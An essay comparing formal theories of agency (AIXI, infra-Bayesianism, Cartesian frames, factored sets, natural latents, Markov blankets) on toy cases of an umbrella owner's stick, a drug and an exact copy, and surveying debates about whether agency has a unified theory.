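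| | a computer displays the digit | somebody painted a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| digit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| digit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows differ in the first column but not in the second. This matches the bridge transform, under which the program must be running in the first case but not in the second.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. The rows of a frame are options an agent could choose, but these rows are candidate values for a digit of π, which no agent chooses. Only one of them is logically possible, and the modeler may not know which. Physicalism also uses hypotheses under which some output of the agent's program leads to a contradiction. In a table, the row for that output would have an empty cell, which a frame doesn't allow. Filling the cell with an ordinary world would change the agent's decisions, because the worst-case rule depends on the cell being empty.

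## Do the different starting points amount to different pictures of what an agent is?

If two theories picture an agent the same way, they should agree about cases where it is hard to tell who is acting. In one such case, the umbrella owner holds a stick that might or might not count as part of her. In another, somebody gives her the drug that makes her leave her umbrella behind whatever the weather. In a third, a neighbor owns a machine that runs an exact copy of her, and he does whatever the copy decides.

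### The stick

Suppose she wants to ring a doorbell that she can reach only with the stick, which snaps one time in five. Ringing the bell is worth 10 and failing to ring it is worth 0. If the boundary runs between her palm and the stick, a snap is an event in her environment, and she does as well as possible by reaching every time, which is worth 8 on average. If the boundary runs around the tip of the stick, her actions are "press" and "don't press", and the best policy is to always press, which is worth 10. She and the stick together press only four times in five, so she now does worse than the best policy. Universal AI and infra-Bayesianism allow both descriptions because the modeler supplies the alphabets.

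A Cartesian frame with the boundary at her palm looks like this:

| | stick holds | stick snaps |
|---|---|---|
| reach | rings | silent |
| don't reach | silent | silent |

The woman can prevent the bell from ringing but can't ensure that it rings, so she doesn't control it. If the stick counts as part of the agent, the agent's options include whether the stick snaps, the table has only one column, and the agent controls whether the bell rings. The two tables don't conflict, because the woman is a subagent of the larger agent made up of her and the stick. But the second table treats the stick as if it could choose whether to snap, which it can't.

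In a factored set, her intention and the stick's condition are two factors, and the history of the ringing contains both, whichever of them we call hers. The theory of natural latents has no agent whose boundary could move, but its results still depend on which variable we group the stick with. Suppose her palm and the stick's handle are either both muddy or both clean. If we group the stick with the doorbell, either observed variable tells us whether there is mud, so the natural latent has to include that information. But if we group the stick with her, only one variable contains the mud, and the latent leaves it out.

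Kenton and colleagues' experiments can separate her from the stick. If somebody disconnects the bell and tells her, she stops reaching, but the stick stays just as brittle, so her reaching is a decision and the stick's snapping isn't. A model that lists only the tip of the stick and the bell would make the tip's movement the decision. Markov blankets allow a boundary at either her palm or the stick, because her brain gives no further information about the bell once we know the state of her palm, and her palm gives none once we know the state of the stick.

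Only infra-Bayesian physicalism excludes the stick outright. Its agent is a program, and the stick doesn't run the program. Neither does her hand.

### The drug

AIXI can't represent the drug, and this affects what it does. Suppose the owner sees the sky each day before she decides, and she can buy a strap beforehand, for 0.5, that keeps the umbrella on her bag. Without the strap, the drug makes her leave the umbrella at home every day, which is worth 6. With it she always has the umbrella, which is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. In her place, AIXI wouldn't buy the strap, because it expects to respond correctly to the sky and get 8.8. It would never correct this expectation, because its own past actions don't change the weights of its hypotheses. Self-AIXI could correct it, and so could the planner of Meulemans and colleagues that treats only the present action as free.

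The original version of infra-Bayesianism can mark events as impossible, but that makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that she can't take the umbrella after the drug. The plan "get the drug, then take the umbrella" then has no possible outcomes. The worst case over an empty set is infinite, so the plan has infinite value, and she would go looking for the drug. Marking events as impossible works in Newcomb's problem because some prediction always matches what she does, so the set is never empty. Physicalism avoids the infinite value because the universe stops running her program in that body.

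A frame can include the drug as a column in which every row leads to a world without an umbrella, so she no longer controls whether she has one. Universal AI can't represent the drug this way because the action she chose is a symbol in the interaction history, whereas an option in a frame needn't appear in the world. In a factored set with a factor for the drug, the history of the umbrella given that she has taken the drug is empty, because her decision makes no difference. In a theory of natural latents, the drug would change the probabilities, but the theory doesn't represent a choice that the drug could override.

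Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, her leaving the umbrella at home while the drug lasts isn't a decision, because she would leave it there even if the rain got worse. If the person who gave her the drug would have acted differently had the effects been different, the decision is his. Her senses and muscles may still form a Markov blanket between her brain and the weather, so someone who identifies agents by their blankets would find the same agent as before.

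### The copy

The neighbor with the machine plays against her in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. He does whatever the copy does, so she will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects.

*Embedded Agency* points out that theories like AIXI require the agent to be larger than its environment. A world that contains a copy of the agent is at least as large as the agent, so no environment on AIXI's list contains an AIXI. With a reflective oracle, the list can include environments that contain the copy. But the copy's choice in these environments still can't depend on the action the agent is about to take. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, the agent therefore compares its two options with the copy's behavior held fixed, and it defects. Meulemans and colleagues' agent considers only universes where it and its copy act alike,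 so it cooperates. Agents in both versions of infra-Bayesianism also cooperate. The original version rules out wrong predictions, and physicalism treats the agent and its copy as one program.

In a frame, the agent controls both players' moves if the modeler puts the copy in the rows, but only her own move if the copy is in the columns. In a factored set, the two moves are the same partition and so a single variable. If we observe the moves as separate variables, their natural latent is whether the pair cooperates. That latent would be the same if the copy had learned his habits from the agent, or if both had learned them from a teacher. Kenton and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover agents that share a goal, and an exact copy presumably shares the agent's goal.

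The copy breaks the Markov blanket. Suppose she has made a decision but hasn't moved yet. Her senses and muscles don't show the decision, but the machine next door does. Her internal states and the outside world are therefore still statistically dependent given the blanket, and the equation fails. A modeler could restore it by drawing one blanket around her and the machine, but the agent would then have two bodies, hers and the machine's.

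| theory | stick | drug | copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| universal AI | answers for whichever boundary it is given | can't state it | can't state it; with a reflective oracle, she defects |
| Meulemans and colleagues' one-step planner | same | answers: she can foresee it | answers: she cooperates, contradicting the line above |
| infra-Bayesianism, original version | same | can't state it | answers: she cooperates |
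| infra-Bayesian physicalism | answers: never part of her | answers: her program stops running there | answers: she cooperates |
| Cartesian frames | answers: either boundary, contradicting physicalism | answers: she loses control of the umbrella | gives two answers, depending on the table |
| finite factored sets | states it, but nothing marks the agent | answers: her policy stops mattering | answers: the two moves are one variable |
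| natural latents | can't state it, but the latent may change | can't state it | finds what the moves share, not who chose |
| Kenton and colleagues' test | answers, relative to the variables listed | answers: she has no decision | not covered by the guarantee |
| Markov blankets | both boundaries pass | the boundary can survive, contradicting the test above | the boundary fails |

The contradiction about the stick could come from people using the word "agent" differently, but the one about the copy can't, because two theories prescribe different moves for the same woman in the same game, and one move earns 3 while the other earns 1.

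### One subject with many mechanisms

One response is that the theories describe different parts of a single subject. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth, who analyzed joint AIXI with Hutter, compares agency to life. All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics, and most or all carry genetic information in DNA, but they work through many different mechanisms. Wyeth thinks agency is similar. Economists, statisticians, game theorists and learning theorists share powerful ideas such as probability, and different kinds of agents tend to solve common problems in similar ways. He is disputing a common claim among agent foundations researchers that everyone is confused about agency. "Confused" suggests that people lack even the right concepts, and he is about 65% confident that this is simply wrong.

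The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the complaint is about the current paradigm, expected-utility maximization, whose anomalies and limitations suggest that a much better one can be found. He compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when many equations used space and time to make accurate predictions even though the existing concepts of space and time were flawed. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that he doesn't expect a very clean theory of agents with limited memory and computing power. Physics has had elegant unified theories, but he sees no reason to assume that limited rationality will have one.

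Another commenter appealed to a correspondence principle, under which a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed, just as newer physical theories reproduce the results of older ones where the older ones work. Wyeth replied that this constrains any clean theory but doesn't show that one exists.

He is right, as the example of the owner who doesn't know whether she lives in the wet place or the dry one shows. Her probability that she lives in the wet place starts at 1/3 and then depends only on the number of rainy days minus the number of dry ones. Suppose her memory is limited, so that she either remembers only the last three days or keeps a running count of this difference that can't go above 3 or below −3. Then it rains for five days and stays dry for three.

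| memory | rainy minus dry days | chance of rain tomorrow | umbrella? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 2 | 0.73 | take it |
| last three days | −3 | 0.20 | leave it |
| count that stops at 3 | 0 | 0.40 | take it |

Both limited rules approach the ideal as the 3 grows, so the ideal theory doesn't determine which of them describes a limited agent.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, objected to the comparison with life from the other direction. After Linnaeus, a biologist could classify every known species and might have thought the subject was well understood, without suspecting what Darwin would add. Benson-Tilsen thinks even biologists in 1900 lacked basic concepts, such as the networks through which genes regulate one another. Wyeth answered that today's understanding of agency is probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, though he said he doesn't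 know the history well enough to be sure. Benson-Tilsen also argued that minds may be easier to theorize about than organisms in one respect. A mind can aim itself at a result and correct its own course, whereas an embryo carries out many narrow adaptations and may never recover from a disturbance.

The table supports Wyeth's picture in places. Natural latents describe the concepts an agent might use, so it is no defect that the theory doesn't cover the drug, just as it is no defect that a theory of eyesight doesn't cover digestion. But the theories that make recommendations overlap, and where they do, they disagree about the copy. Wyeth can't attribute this disagreement to the messiness of limited agents, because all the agents in the example are idealized.

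The cases don't give Ngo much support either. The agent that defects and the one built by Meulemans and colleagues both maximize expected reward, and differ only in how they take the copy's move to depend on their own. Cartesian frames contain no utilities, but the modeler still has to decide where the copy belongs. Expected utility may have serious anomalies, but these three cases mostly expose assumptions about the agent's boundary. One commenter on *agency is not a natural kind and why that might matter* calls the axioms behind expected utility more relevant to decision theory than to agency, and reports having explained agency in talks without mentioning them.

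### A simple theory, not yet finished

Vanessa Kosoy expects agency to have a simple mathematical theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists its faults as problems to solve. One of them, which she calls Cartesian privilege, is that AIXI prefers hypotheses that are short to state in terms of its own actions and percepts. Physicists prefer theories with short equations for particles or fields, and the same physics would be far more complicated if written as equations for the colors reaching points on somebody's retina. AIXI therefore reasons as if its own place in the universe were special. Physicalism was Kosoy and Appel's attempt to remove that assumption, and it is the only theory in the table that answers all three cases without starting from a boundary.

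Other problems on her list don't show up in the three cases. One is that people care about things they don't directly observe, such as how many others suffer from malaria, while AIXI's rewards are part of its percepts. Another is traps, which are mistakes nobody can undo. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing indicates which, no learning method can guarantee a good result, because the only way to find out is to walk through one.

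Kosoy doesn't count expected utility as a problem. She considers theorems such as Savage's to be evidence for it but not conclusive proof, and thinks the large body of successful theory built on it is a stronger argument. Infra-Bayesianism departs from expected utility in a useful way, but she says one can restate an infra-Bayesian agent as an expected-utility maximizer playing a game against Murphy. This is a good reply to Ngo if the restated theory remains as fruitful. The restatement alone proves little because, as she notes when discussing how to identify agents, one can credit any policy with a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy.

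Her evidence that there is something general to find comes partly from human evolution. Natural selection favored people who could gather berries and run away from lions, but their descendants can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that capable learners share some property that guarantees good performance far beyond the conditions that produced them. A theory that covers every agent might also be simple, because it can leave out whatever distinguishes one agent from another. It could therefore be shorter than a full account of any of them, but it could also have very little content.

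Kosoy and Wyeth disagree most directly about limited agents. Kosoy hopes to find a prior that prefers simple hypotheses, is rich enough to describe the real world, and lets an agent learn and plan in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. She considers it plausible that the algorithms that train today's neural networks already come close to using such a prior. If somebody found one, the theory of limited agents might be cleaner than Wyeth expects. In 2023 she wrote that the research had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole effort, but that most of the work remained.

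Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, cites the theory of computation as a precedent. Alan Turing worked out what computation is without running experiments, and once researchers had a good definition, they could prove things about computers that nobody had built. A commenter replied that computation may be a rare exception, since people have tried and failed to formalize many other intuitive ideas. Computation was also defined from two different starting points in the 1930s, Turing's imaginary machine with a tape and Alonzo Church's rules for rewriting expressions, and both definitions picked out exactly the same computable functions. That agreement was strong evidence that both had captured something real. The theories in the table have not so far agreed in this way. Physicalism also still needs somebody to supply the agent's program, and Kosoy lists the question of which systems are agents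 among her open problems.

### What would selection favor?

Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, asks for an agent's "type signature", a term from programming for the kind of thing a piece of data is and what it takes in and gives out. He divides the question into three parts:

- representation: what an agent consists of, such as a utility function and a probability distribution
- interfaces: what passes between these components, and between the agent and its surroundings
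- embedding: how this abstract structure relates to the physical system that carries it out

The five research programs give different answers to these questions because they start from different objects. Wentworth instead wants to derive the answers with selection theorems, which would show what type of agent tends to result from evolution, neural network training or competition for profit across a broad class of environments. He hopes that most such results will eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems, or even one.

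Wentworth counts some older results as partial examples. Coherence theorems show that an agent either behaves like an expected-utility maximizer or follows a strategy that some other strategy beats. They derive the utilities and probabilities but take as given the bets through which the agent interacts with the world. In a related argument, he concludes that such an agent has several utility functions if it also has internal states that affect its preferences. It then avoids only those options that are worse for one of them and better for none. Animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and this observation from biology is a candidate for a new theorem.

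Charlie Steiner, commenting under the post, asked why he couldn't model people as having yes-or-no beliefs for one purpose and probabilities for another. Wentworth replied that "we don't get to arbitrarily choose the type signature", because it depends on the system. His example was somebody who wants a single best estimate from a model in which two very different values are likely. The average of the two may be nearly impossible under the model. Steiner expected that people would still choose how to describe an agent mainly by what they need the description for, such as comparing two models' ratings of the same possible future.

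Wentworth is right that some descriptions misrepresent a system, but selection would not pick out one description for every row of the table. Selection on results alone can't determine whether the stick is part of its owner, because she rings the bell four times in five under either description. Jiang showed that the value of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Selection could matter only if building her differently, for example with a brain that treats the stick as a limb, made her ring the bell more often.

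In the case of the copy, the strategy that selection favors depends on whom players meet. If players always meet copies of themselves, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread. If players meet strangers, half of whom cooperate, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3, so defectors spread. *Understanding Selection Theorems* makes the same point about how agents represent the world. A grid of pixels is a poor way to represent most worlds but works well for Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs, so the essay concludes that the value of a type signature depends completely on the environment. A theorem about a broad class of environments could still hold, but only for features that help in nearly all of them.

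DragonGod, reviewing *Selection Theorems*, likes the program but doubts that "agent" is the right type to look for. A language model trained only to predict text is powerful without fitting the usual idea of an agent, and viewing a calculator as an agent doesn't help predict what it will display. DragonGod would ask more generally what kinds of things an optimization process produces. That broader question would suit theories such as natural latents, which don't need an agent.

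### Tools for describing things

Steiner's question about beliefs is also a good argument for treating a starting object as a tool rather than a claim about what exists. We can describe the same umbrella owner with a table, a set of factors or a joint distribution, and nothing about her requires us to pick one. Garrabrant keeps looking one level below whatever he last took as given, which is easier to understand if his objects are tools than if one of them is the real one.

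One commenter under Wyeth's post took the idea further, arguing that people get confused about agents because they look for a separate entity in the world, when the separation comes from how they frame their observations. Another replied that this argument would prove that nothing is separate from anything. The second commenter said that the molecules in a chair bind to one another far more strongly than to the floor, that far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between the two of them, and that any sufficiently detailed description would have to include these gaps. The first commenter answered that calling something a gap already relies on a model, but agreed that models with separate things in them predict better.

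The second commenter's argument is more useful for finding agents. If some boundaries mark large gaps and others don't, the choice among them is not arbitrary, even when several are acceptable. The argument works least well for the owner and her stick. She grips the stick loosely, but a good deal of information passes between her hand and the stick while she is feeling her way with it, so the gap shifts with what she is doing, which was Bohr's point.

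In the same thread, a participant who thinks of agents as a cluster of similar things, without a sharp definition, counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm, the company Amazon and a rocket steered by a standard filtering algorithm as agents, but not evolution by natural selection. Kenton and colleagues' test would probably give the opposite answers for the rocket and evolution. If somebody secretly swapped the rocket's thrusters, a fixed program would go on steering as before, so the rocket alone fails for the same reason as the thermostat. Evolution would have produced different animals in a different environment, much as training would have produced a different policy. The participant also said that a precise definition is unlikely and that AI safety doesn't need one. If so, this disagreement matters little, but someone who wants to search an AI system for the part that has goals needs a test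 that gives a definite result.

The tool view fits the stick best, since an observer can move the boundary to suit the question. It fits the drug and the copy less well, because in those cases the agent itself may plan with the theory. An observer can replace an unsuitable description, but an agent that plans as AIXI does will keep declining the strap, and an agent that holds the copy's move fixed will keep getting a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3.
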